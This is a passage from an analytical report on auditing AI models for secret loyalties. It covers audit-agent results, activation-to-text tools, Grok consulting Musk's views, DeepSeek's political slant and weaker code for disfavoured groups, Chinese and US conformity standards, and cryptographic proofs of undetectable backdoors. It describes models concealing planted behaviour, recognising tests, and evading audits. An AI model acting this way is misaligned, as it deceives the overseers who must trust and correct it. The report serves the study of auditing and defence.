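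White-box tools did worse, and their value depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of concealment training, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had received the stronger kind, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. The hardest models to audit had learned from examples of the behaviour and received the stronger concealment training. The agent succeeded in only 22.2% of runs on these models on average, and no tool of any kind added more than about two points.

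These percentages cover all 14 behaviours, so they don't measure how often agents detected the Russian loyalty. Flattery shows up in almost any conversation, but a preference for Russia may appear only when somebody raises a relevant policy. The researchers had also used some of the models with this loyalty to adjust their tools, so the tools could look better on it than on an unfamiliar one. An agent would also pass by reporting a pro-Russian bias, even if it didn't show that anyone had planted it.

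Another of the behaviours resembles a loyalty, though it isn't labelled as one. Some of the models gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary questioning rarely exposed this, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the agent had these models write the user's side of many conversations, they kept producing users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the models treated researchers from different companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. Both models had received the weaker training in concealment.

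The result is valuable because the technique revealed the activation condition, which auditors otherwise have to guess. The technique does not work on every loyalty. Lamerton and Roger's auditors tried a similar one and got nothing from it without the politician's name.

A sparse autoencoder did help with the models that were sceptical of AI regulation. On one of them, the agent succeeded in one run out of 16 with ordinary questioning. With the autoencoder, it noticed features about AI governance, asked about particular laws and succeeded in eight runs. With either of two black-box tools, it succeeded in 15.

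Often the agent had good evidence and failed to use it. When one model cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features about the format of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Pushing models towards honesty made the audits worse because the models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on those. Haiku 4.5 is a small model. Much stronger ones now exist, so an agent built today might well get more out of the same tools, but the models that need auditing have also become stronger.

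*AuditBench* probably also overstates how well white-box tools work, because its researchers planted each behaviour with short, narrow training, which tends to leave readable traces in the activations. A loyalty that somebody had mixed into months of ordinary training might be harder to detect.

### Translating internal activity into text

An auditor might prefer a description in plain English to a list of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how to produce one by training two copies of the model under study. One copy receives a list of internal activations and writes a short text about it. The other receives only the text and learns to rebuild the list from it. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, so the text has to carry information about the activations.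 After training, the rebuilt lists accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

This procedure doesn't guarantee that the text is true, so the researchers checked some of it in other ways. In one check, the description suggested that a model writing a couplet planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted both versions back into activations and used the difference to alter the model's own activations. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme to match.

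The descriptions also helped Anthropic explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. They suggested that the model had wrongly inferred that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which the questions had been translated into English but the answers had not. An auditor could investigate a suspected loyalty in the same order, first examining the model's internals and then using the findings to decide which part of the training data to read.

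The most relevant test for an outside auditor reused the model from the auditing game. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave it to AI agents that could read these descriptions, and some found its hidden motive without the training data that had caused it. According to Noqta, the agents succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, against under 3% for agents with other tools. If each attempt had a 13% chance of success and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would have about a 75% chance of producing at least one success. The auditors would then have to pick the right report out of ten. They would also need the model's internal activations, which team 4 did not have.

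The same tool can help auditors judge their own tests by showing when a model treats a situation as a test without saying so. Noqta reports that the tool's descriptions showed Opus 4.6 doing this in about 16% of trials involving destructive code and 26% of problems from a coding benchmark. Anthropic found signs of it in under 1% of real conversations.

Tools of this kind now matter a good deal to Anthropic's safety work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the company's interpretability team used to seek a complete account of how a model works, but found this difficult and turned to research that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change by December 2025, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic's team changed direction partly because Claude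 Mythos 5.2, like GPT-6 Astra, can solve more problems without writing down its reasoning than earlier models could.

Lindsey reports more success with translating internal activity into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools on models in use. The company also studies internal activity when it investigates misconduct, for instance to learn what a model was "thinking" when it attacked a real computer system. But the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be the main defence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions usually get the theme right but can invent the details. If a text mentions a historical dynasty, the description may name a king from that dynasty who does not appear in the text. This known weakness would be particularly dangerous in a search for traitors. With the ministry's planning model, the tool might correctly report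 that the model favours one of the generals but name the wrong one.

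## Political leanings found or tested for in deployed models

In July 2025 some users of Grok 4, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed that it looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Unlike researchers who audit a model organism, users of this commercial product could not check their conclusions against a record of what, if anything, somebody had planted.

### Grok 4 and its owner's opinions

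*Grok*, a weblog post by Simon Willison (2025), describes his test of the claim that Grok consults Musk's views on controversial questions. He paid $22.50 for a month's access and reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt. He asked which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, and demanded a one-word answer. Grok's visible reasoning included the statement that Musk's stance could provide context because of his influence. It then searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel".

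The evidence was a handful of transcripts. Willison knew of two other users who had seen Grok search for Musk's views, and of one who saw it look for its own earlier statements instead and answer "Palestine". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that users also saw Grok search for his views on abortion and US immigration. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* describes a deployed model as "systematically" consulting one person before it answered some sensitive questions. "Systematically" is a little strong, since neither Willison nor The Decoder gives a figure for how often this happened.

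Willison then looked for an instruction that would explain this behaviour. Grok readily repeated its system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before each conversation. The prompt did not mention Musk and told Grok to look for sources representing all sides. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, it ran five searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides' arguments. His best guess was that Grok knew that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI, so when asked for its own opinion, it looked for Musk's. He thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended this.

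A few days later xAI gave much the same explanation. It said the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. Willison recorded that xAI responded by adding a line to the system prompt telling Grok to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

The explanation fits Willison's experiment with the wording, but he could not confirm it without access to the weights or the training data. The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions* mentions Musk's efforts to make Grok a challenger to what he considers "woke" orthodoxy, though it treats the searches as a separate problem. Only xAI's training records could show whether those efforts taught Grok to defer to him. The new line in Grok's instructions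 did not change its weights, so the tendency might return if somebody ran the model without that line.

If nobody caused Grok's habit of searching for Musk's views on purpose, it was not a secret loyalty. It was also easy to detect, since anyone could read the searches. But it did give Grok a way to find out what its owner currently thought, which a loyal agent may need. The transcripts show only that Grok consulted Musk's views, not that it followed them. An auditor could have tested this by giving Grok invented search results in which Musk took the opposite side. If its answer had changed too, that would have been evidence that it followed him.

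### DeepSeek's answers about China

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published tests of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the four American models tested, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic.

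A model can agree with four times as many misleading claims as another and still do so in a small share of its answers. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1, the best of the three models, agreed with misleading Chinese Communist Party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones. The political test had 190 questions, according to the technology news site iHLS.

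The language of the questions mattered even more for Kimi K2 Thinking, from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model agreed, on average, with about 26% of Party talking points when questioned in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions, so these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. An auditor who worked only in English would have missed most of the slant, much as auditors miss a planted loyalty when they never create its activation condition.

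An auditor also has to know whether the slant is in the model or in the company's app. China Media Project's *DeepSeeking Truth* (2025) passes on an observation that DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, would discuss Tiananmen and Xi Jinping when people ran it on their own computers. Later models were stricter. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) cites data from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai showing that R1-0528 was the most tightly controlled DeepSeek model yet. R1-0528 was also the most censored Chinese model in CAISI's tests.

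CAISI's scores do not establish that anybody trained the models to favour the Party, because Chinese-language text contains a great deal of official opinion and a model could absorb some of it by accident. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* gives a reason to doubt that this is the whole explanation. Models from DeepSeek and other Chinese developers often refuse questions about Tiananmen or answer them falsely, but they sometimes answer correctly, so they have knowledge they usually suppress. The developers also have a clear motive, because Chinese rules openly require AI services to uphold "core socialist values".

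The American testers also had a motive. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* notes that President Trump's AI Action Plan had called for tests of whether Chinese models agreed with state narratives. CAISI's political test covered only one government's narratives, so it cannot show whether DeepSeek is unusual or whether most models favour their home government. That would require scoring American models on the US government's claims in the same way. NIST lists five domains for CAISI's later evaluation of DeepSeek V4, and politics is not among them.

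### Worse code for Tibet

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, looked for bias in a model's work rather than in its opinions. The researchers ran DeepSeek-R1 directly from its published weights to avoid any filters in DeepSeek's app. They wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 versions of irrelevant details about the customer, such as its industry and location, including one version with no details. They ran every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests, and another AI model scored the security of the code.

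Without added details, 19% of the code was vulnerable. When the customer was an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. That is an increase of about eight percentage points, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50%. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, also made the code significantly less secure.

The Tibet figure comes from 250 answers, 68 of them vulnerable. If the baseline comes from the same number and the answers are independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large in about 3% of comparisons, or three or four of the 120. CrowdStrike does not mention correcting for the number of comparisons. But anyone familiar with Chinese politics would have named the affected groups in advance, and chance would not explain that pattern. The scoring model agreed with a human on 91% of a sample of 85 answers, but errors unrelated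 to politics would tend to make a real difference look smaller, not create one.

In a follow-up, the researchers asked for a complete web application and combined several sensitive terms in the request, including Uyghurs. The model produced a working site with a sign-up form and a panel for managing accounts, but the site never checked whether visitors had logged in, so anyone could open the panel. Every repetition of the test produced severe flaws. A site for a football fan club also had flaws, but they were much less serious.

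R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. It often planned the task in detail in its reasoning, then refused in its final answer. Since the researchers ran the model without any outside filter, the refusals must have come from the weights.

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain the insecure code, and doubts that DeepSeek trained the model to write it. It suggests emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave in one narrow way unexpectedly changes its behaviour elsewhere. Training that associated Uyghurs with something bad might have made the model do worse work for them. That is plausible, but the same code would suit a Chinese intelligence service that wanted to break into Uyghur organisations' computers. The customers in CrowdStrike's test also included the Islamic State. A general reaction to disapproved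 groups would be more likely if R1 wrote worse code for them too, but CrowdStrike gives no figure for the Islamic State.

Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, discusses CrowdStrike's results alongside Grok's deference to Musk. CrowdStrike's method is much more useful to a loyalty auditor than Willison's because it compares how well a model does the same task for different people. The ministry's auditors would make the same comparison by swapping the general's name for his rival's.

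### China's question banks

China's government tests AI services for the political conformity that CAISI counts against them. The current standard, Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba were among the organisations that drafted it. It applies to companies that offer generative AI to the public, and they must build three banks of questions:

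| What the questions test | Minimum size of the bank | Minimum number used in a test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are safe | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the listed risks |
| Whether the model refuses what it should | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Whether it answers what it should | 500 | 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |

The standard lists 31 risks, eight of which come under violations of core socialist values, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and undermining national unity. The others include discrimination, copyright infringement and bad medical information. The questions a model should answer cover China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse all political questions.

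The main bank must include at least 50 questions on each of the eight risks related to socialist values, or 400 in all. If a company includes only the minimum, these questions make up a fifth of a bank of 2,000, and a random test of 1,000 would contain about 200 of them. The pass mark allows 100 unsafe answers, so a model could fail half of these questions and still pass this part if it answered everything else safely. The refusal test would probably catch such a model, but the overall score alone is weak evidence of its politics.

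The company applying the standard has full access to its own model and training data. For instance, it must check at least 4,000 items of each type of data by hand and find at least 96% acceptable. Regulators and outside evaluators can use the same methods. Because the content test applies to the model's raw output, before any filter, it would push companies to train the required politics into the weights. Intent is easy to establish because the government publishes what it wants, though no one can tell from a test score which training step produced a particular answer.

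The standard also requires companies to inspect their models regularly for backdoors and deal with any they find. This requirement is much closer to a loyalty audit, but much vaguer. An assessor checks that the company has a method for detecting backdoors and has kept records of using it. The standard sets no minimum number of tests or detection rate, and nobody has to ask whom a backdoor would benefit. A ruler who relied on it could measure fairly precisely what a model tells the public, but would learn almost nothing about whether somebody else could take control of the model. Even the precise requirements may be loosely enforced. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated the standard, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

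### The American test for neutrality

In the United States, President Trump's order of 23 July 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), covers AI models bought by federal agencies. Under the order, the government should hesitate to regulate what private companies' models do, but must not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of such an ideology.

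The order sets out two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, guidance that bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. The exception resembles the distinction between open and secret loyalties, since a political slant is more acceptable if the developer discloses it.

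Testing a model's answers cannot establish whether its developer built in a slant intentionally. OMB relies mostly on documents. Every seller must supply its acceptable use policy, a description of the model, user guidance and a way to report bad answers. An agency that wants more can ask for the system prompt, details of training and changes made to satisfy foreign governments. It can also ask for the seller's own tests for bias, such as pairs of prompts on political subjects. But OMB tells agencies to avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable, and it does not set a number of questions or a pass mark. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting sellers evaluate themselves.

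The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for much of the government, spent most of 2026 turning the principles into a contract clause. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the March draft called for commercial efforts to comply, and the June draft required companies to "ensure" that their models complied. The final version requires only reasonable efforts to make a model accurate and objective, as Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. It took effect on 19 October, and *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* notes that formal rulemaking will follow.

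The final clause gives the government the right to run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and to suspend a model at any time. The clause apparently doesn't define "unsolicited ideological content". In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says she does not know exactly what the phrase means and worries that officials could use it to exclude companies whose content they dislike. Without changing the contract's wording, the government could, for example, treat criticism of the president as ideological content and praise of him as accuracy, and so use a test for neutrality to check for deference.

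### Acceptable answers and loyal ones

These tests share some methods with a loyalty audit, such as paired prompts and comparison models, and a loyalty auditor could copy CAISI's use of several languages. But the Chinese standard also suggests that companies use their safety questions to improve a model and then test it again. This makes sense for a censor, who wants the model to give acceptable answers, but it would be a serious mistake for a loyalty auditor, who needs the answers as evidence of how the model will act elsewhere.

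A model's political opinions are also a poor guide to whom it would obey. If two factions of a ruling party fought for control of the capital, each might accuse the other of subverting the state. A model that had passed China's tests would refuse to help subversives, but its score would not show which faction it would consider subversive. It might side with whoever controlled the official media, or with a general whose name never appeared in the question bank.

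The American principles leave a similar gap. A military robot could be neutral between Republicans and Democrats, and accurate about history, while carrying out any order from the president, including an order to help the president stay in office after losing an election. OMB's requirements also do not apply to national security systems, though it encourages agencies to follow them there where practicable. A defence ministry's planning model could therefore enter service without even a test of its opinions.

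## Whether certifying loyalty is harder than exposing a planted one

An auditor can expose a secret loyalty in the ministry's planning model by proving one case in which the model served the general and nobody had disclosed that it would, but certifying that the model serves only the ministry requires ruling out every such case, whoever might have planted a loyalty and whatever situation the model might encounter.

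### One case or all of them

Let *S*(*p*, *c*) mean that in circumstances *c* the model advances *p*'s interests at the expense of the model's proper principal. Let *N* be the principal named on the certificate.

- Exposing a loyalty means finding some undisclosed *p* and some *c* for which *S*(*p*, *c*) is true.
- Certifying a loyalty means showing that the model serves *N* in every *c*, that *S*(*p*, *c*) is false for every other *p* and every *c*, and that the model has no competing goal of its own.

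Failed attempts to expose a hidden loyalty are therefore some evidence for a certificate of loyalty but never proof of it, while a single exposure disproves it. If 3,000 tests produce no disloyal act, an auditor can be 95% confident that the model acts disloyally in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 situations like those tested. But if none of the tests resembled a mutiny, the result is a poor guide to what the model would do in one.

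Exposing a planted loyalty is harder than the symbols suggest, because one suspicious transcript does not prove it exists. When Lamerton and Roger compared their AI judge with human labels on 50 conversations, the two disagreed on five, and in all five the judge had flagged loyalty and the human had not. An auditor who suspects the model is loyal to the general has to reproduce the behaviour and make the usual comparisons with other generals and with the model before fine-tuning. After that, anyone can repeat the demonstration, and the auditor can stop searching.

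A certifier also has to decide what counts as loyalty. Suppose the ruler orders a retreat that the model expects will lose him his throne. A model that follows his orders will retreat, while one that serves his interests may refuse. Either could be loyal in its own way, so a certificate could badly mislead him if it doesn't specify which kind of loyalty the auditors tested for.

People who fear coups sometimes need certification, as a ruler does. Exposing a planted loyalty is enough for a prosecutor, or for a company that wants to deter its engineers from planting one. But a parliament that lets a model into the army needs to know that nobody has planted a loyalty in it, which is also a claim about every principal and every circumstance. The ruler's certificate is still more demanding, because he needs a model that acts for him during a constitutional crisis, while parliament can accept one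 that does nothing. He also has to treat the model's respect for the law as a competing loyalty, since it might lead the model to refuse him.

### What the ruler already knows

The ruler does have advantages. Auditors who suspect a secret loyalty have to guess whom the model serves and then impersonate him convincingly, whereas a ruler can give the model an order with his own voice and credentials and see whether it obeys. He can also list the people most likely to betray him, and his intelligence service can probably rank them sensibly. If he paid for the model, he may own the weights, training data and logs, which a commercial company's customers would not normally get.

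Lamerton and Roger's auditors began to succeed only when they knew the name of the man the model secretly served. A ruler knows whom his model should serve, which helps him test whether it obeys him. But to test whether it also secretly serves a rival, he needs the rival's name. The model may well be loyal to both until they disagree, so the ruler's most useful tests would have him and each rival in turn give it incompatible orders.

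Owning the records is probably more useful to the ruler than having the list of rivals, because a log entry or a batch of odd training examples can implicate someone he never thought to suspect. But it also makes him dependent on the people who keep them, whom he has the same reasons to distrust as his auditors.

### Fifty thousand audits

Auditors can estimate the cost of a full search from Banerjee's count of about 25 high-priority principals, plus up to 2,000 more if technical insiders are included. Suppose they think of 100 circumstances that might activate a loyalty and try each one 20 times for each principal. Lamerton and Roger ran the same number of Petri audits, 20, in each of their settings. The table also gives the cost at an invented price of $5 of computing per audit.

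| Principals | Circumstances | Audits | Cost at $5 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 50,000 | $250,000 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 4 million | $20 million |
| 25 | Every pair of the 100 (4,950) | About 2.5 million | About $12 million |
| 2,000 | Every pair of the 100 (4,950) | 198 million | About $1 billion |

A state that can afford an army of robots can easily afford the first two rows. Exposing a hidden loyalty costs somewhat less than certifying that there is none, because a certifier has to test every combination, while an auditor looking for a loyalty can start with the most likely suspects and stop at the first proven case. If every combination were equally likely, that auditor would stop about halfway through on average.

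The cost of computing is therefore a minor obstacle. The number of circumstances is a much larger one. The figure of 100 is an assumption, because nobody can count the situations a model might meet, although auditors can count the people with the motive and means to plant a loyalty. The last two rows cover a loyalty that takes effect only when two circumstances occur at once, such as a mutiny and a fuel shortage. If it needs three, the 25 principals alone require about 81 million audits.

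Twenty trials may also not be enough. If the model recognised most audits as tests and showed its loyalty in only 2% of them, as in the earlier example, 20 trials would miss the loyalty about two times in three.

A search this long also produces more false alarms. The first two rows require 2,000 audits for each principal, so if one audit in 1,000 wrongly shows loyalty, every person on the list will be falsely accused about twice. Repeating the search on a copy from before fine-tuning would double the number of audits. Even then, the auditors would have searched only for loyalties to people, and not for a goal of the model's own, which has no principal to put on the list.

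### After a clean result

Imagine 1,000 models, of which 5% have a planted loyalty. An audit catches 70% of the planted loyalties and wrongly flags 10% of the other models. These numbers are invented, and the detection rate is generous compared with black-box audits so far.

| | Models with a planted loyalty | Sound models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The audit raises an alarm | 35 | 95 | 130 |
| The audit finds nothing | 15 | 855 | 870 |

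If the audit finds nothing, there is still a 1.7% chance (15 in 870) that the model has a planted loyalty. If it raises an alarm, the chance is only 27% (35 in 130). An alarm is therefore far from proof of a planted loyalty, and anyone who arrested the general because of one would be wrong almost three times in four.

Auditors can investigate an alarm, because it comes with a transcript or a measurement, but a clean result gives them nothing to follow up. If a second, independent audit with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the chance of a planted loyalty rises to 72%, and a third alarm brings it to 95%. A second clean audit would lower the chance from 1.7% to about 0.6% if audits missed loyalties only by chance. But if both audits used the same list of circumstances and the one that triggers the loyalty was not on it, both would miss it, and the chance would stay close to 2% however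 often the auditors repeated the test.

This may be good enough for a ruler. The frightened ruler in the earlier example could accept a 2% chance that the model would remove him within the year, so he could use this one. His auditors would not have certified it in the strict sense, because they would not have ruled out every rival and every circumstance, but rulers make decisions on much worse evidence. His decision also depends heavily on his initial suspicion. If he had started from a 20% chance of a planted loyalty, the same clean audit would leave a 7.7% chance of one, and he would have to refuse the model.

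The risk grows when the ruler needs several models. If ten models come from independent sources and all pass the audit, the chance that at least one has a planted loyalty is 1 − (1 − 0.017)¹⁰, or about 16%. To bring that down to 2%, the audit would have to catch about 97% of planted loyalties instead of 70%. If all ten systems run copies of one model, the chance stays at 1.7%, but any planted loyalty would be present in all ten. Having more separate models gives an auditor more chances to expose a plot, but it also makes it less likely that all of them are loyal, which is what the ruler needs.

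### Backdoors that nobody can find

Cryptographers have shown that even a very thorough search will not always find a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to be able to get any loan approved by changing a few insignificant digits in the application, without the bank noticing.

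Their most general result covers any classifier and relies on digital signatures. Signing requires a secret key, but anyone can check whether a signature is genuine. The backdoored model behaves exactly like the honest one except when an input contains a valid signature. An auditor who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two differ.

The proof assumes that secure signatures exist, which is the same as assuming that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify ‘Master Problem’ Underlying All Cryptography* (2022) explains that much of the cryptography on the internet depends on them, although nobody has proved that they exist.

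A white-box auditor might find the signature check by looking inside the model. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that white-box auditors can fail too, but their proof covers only two simple kinds of model, one built from random features of the data and the other a neural network with a single hidden layer. The dishonest trainer uses the right data and procedure, and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure starts from. To tell the resulting model from an honest one, an auditor would have to solve a problem that researchers believe has no fast solution. For the first kind of model, the problem concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the second, it is finding a planted clique, a group of mutually connected points that somebody has hidden in a random network.

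*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended this to deeper networks. The networks must begin with a fixed random layer that compresses the input, and their later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. Networks with and without the backdoor are so alike that no test can reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power. The person who planted the backdoor can take any input and find a very different one that produces nearly the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can do this in a reasonable time.

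An auditor could study a network built this way forever without being able to certify it. But if a conspirator changed sides and handed over the key, the auditor could prove that the key worked by giving the network two inputs and comparing the outputs. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that an honest developer could also use such a key to prove who trained a model. For backdoors like these, persuading an accomplice to talk would do more to expose them than any improvement in auditing.

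None of this shows that a large language model can carry an undetectable loyalty to a general. The networks in the white-box proofs are far simpler than the ministry's planning model. Bogdanov and colleagues mention other researchers' work that covers some language models, but consider it far from practical. The backdoors in the proofs also respond to a secret key. A model meant to help the general in any mutiny has to respond to ordinary signs of one, which auditors can imitate without forging anything. The theorems are therefore most relevant to a loyalty in which a code word triggers a fixed action, and much less relevant to one that depends on the model's own judgement.

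They may not apply to most backdoors that people plant by tampering with training examples. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) studied backdoors whose trigger rule reaches the model only through the desired responses in those examples. If training can teach the rule to the model, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. Kaneko confirmed this pattern on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

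This helps an auditor who has already seen the backdoor at work and wants to know what else would trigger it. It is much less useful to an auditor who has seen nothing suspicious, because it requires examples of the trigger to start with. Lamerton and Roger used about 60,000 conversations to make a model loyal to their politician, and a ministry that had collected nearly that many examples would probably already know its model was disloyal. Kaneko's proof also doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers, as Goldwasser and colleagues' dishonest trainer does.

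A buyer can sometimes get rid of a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the buyer supply the random numbers used in training and demand a mathematical proof that the company training the model followed the agreed procedure. That would defeat their own white-box backdoors, but it works only if the company provides nothing but computing power and the buyer already knows how to train the model. Further training is less reliable because some signature-based backdoors survive it, and adding random noise to each input helps only if the buyer knows roughly how large a change the trigger makes.

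### Judging one request at a time

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, gave the defender an easier task. Instead of clearing a model in advance, their defender judges one request as it arrives. They describe this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest function *f* and the distribution of inputs it will meet.
2. Chance selects one of those inputs, *x*\*, as the trigger.
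3. The attacker builds a backdoored function *f*\* that gives a different answer from *f* on *x*\*, but differs from it on at most a small fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either *f* with an ordinary input or *f*\* with the trigger, and has to tell which.

A defender with unlimited computing power almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*. Here *d* is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is by the size of the largest set of inputs its functions can label in every possible way. The defender samples the function's answers on other inputs, uses them to predict its answer on the new input, and repeats this with fresh samples. If most predictions disagree with the actual answer, the defender rejects the new input.

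A ministry could try something similar by training several small models to imitate the planning model's everyday decisions. If a new plan gave the general fuel that the imitators would not have sent, an officer would review the plan before the lorries left. This extrapolates from the theorem, and it would work only if peacetime decisions were a good guide to what an honest model would do in a mutiny.

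Real defenders have limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues proved that such defenders can still win if the class of functions is easy to learn from examples, and sometimes even if it is not. A decision tree, for instance, reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. When inputs are uniformly random, the defender can count the questions used for a given input, because a rare trigger usually needs unusually many. But no efficient defence exists for circuits of moderate size, a class broad enough to include almost any practical computation. That result assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two programs with identical behaviour it came from.

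The encouraging results in these theorems assume that the trigger is chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues point out that an attacker who could choose the trigger would find it too easy to hide a backdoor, and a plotter could do exactly that. The discouraging result requires an attacker who deliberately scrambles the function, and they think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a construction. They also note that a defender who had the original key used to build the function could easily find the trigger, so access to the training process may make a defence possible when access to the weights alone does not. This is the best theoretical reason to think that a ruler who really controls the training records could get further than an outside auditor.

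### Whether the new mathematics changes this

All these proofs assume that certain problems are hard, and in 2026 AI systems showed that some problems are easier than experts had thought. In October OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve the logic problem 3-SAT grows as 2 to the power of *cn*, where *n* is the number of variables and *c* is some fixed positive number. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the main part of the new running time as

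2^*O*(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*).

This grows only slightly more slowly than the hypothesis allowed. With a million variables, and ignoring the constant hidden in the *O*, the exponent falls from 1,000,000 to about 970,000. An algorithm whose running time grew only as a fixed power of *n* would endanger one-way functions, but this one is far slower. Known methods of obfuscation need certain problems to take time 2 to the power of *n^c* for some *c* below 1, and the new algorithm is slower than that too. The nearest connection is to planted cliques. The hypothesis was one reason to believe that cliques are hard to find in general, and that reason is gone, but nobody has a fast method for finding planted ones. Russell Impagliazzo, one of the two people who proposed the hypothesis, told AFP in *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that almost nobody would notice any immediate consequences.

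The lattice results were more relevant to the backdoor proofs. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that speeds up attacks on some lattice problems. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thezvi quotes the company as saying that the attack applies to "structured" lattices, whose extra regularity makes encryption more efficient, and that three companion papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices. The lattice-based backdoors rely on unstructured lattices, so they are, if anything, slightly better supported than before. According to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), the attack would also need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who wrote the 2022 backdoor paper with Goldwasser and two others, called the result "very, very theoretical".

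So the impossibility results hold for now, but they could be overturned, since thezvi reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have made further, unpublished advances in cryptography. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) warns against assuming that every mathematical breakthrough breaks encryption, and points out that even if P = NP, the effect on cryptography would depend on how fast the new algorithms were.

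If someone broke a signature scheme, banks and governments could replace it, but a plotter could not easily replace the one inside a model an army already had. Auditors with a stored copy of the weights might then find a backdoor that was undetectable when the plotter planted it. They could not do this with Bogdanov and colleagues' networks, because the tampered networks are almost indistinguishable from honest ones no matter which cryptographic schemes are broken.

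### If alignment is hard

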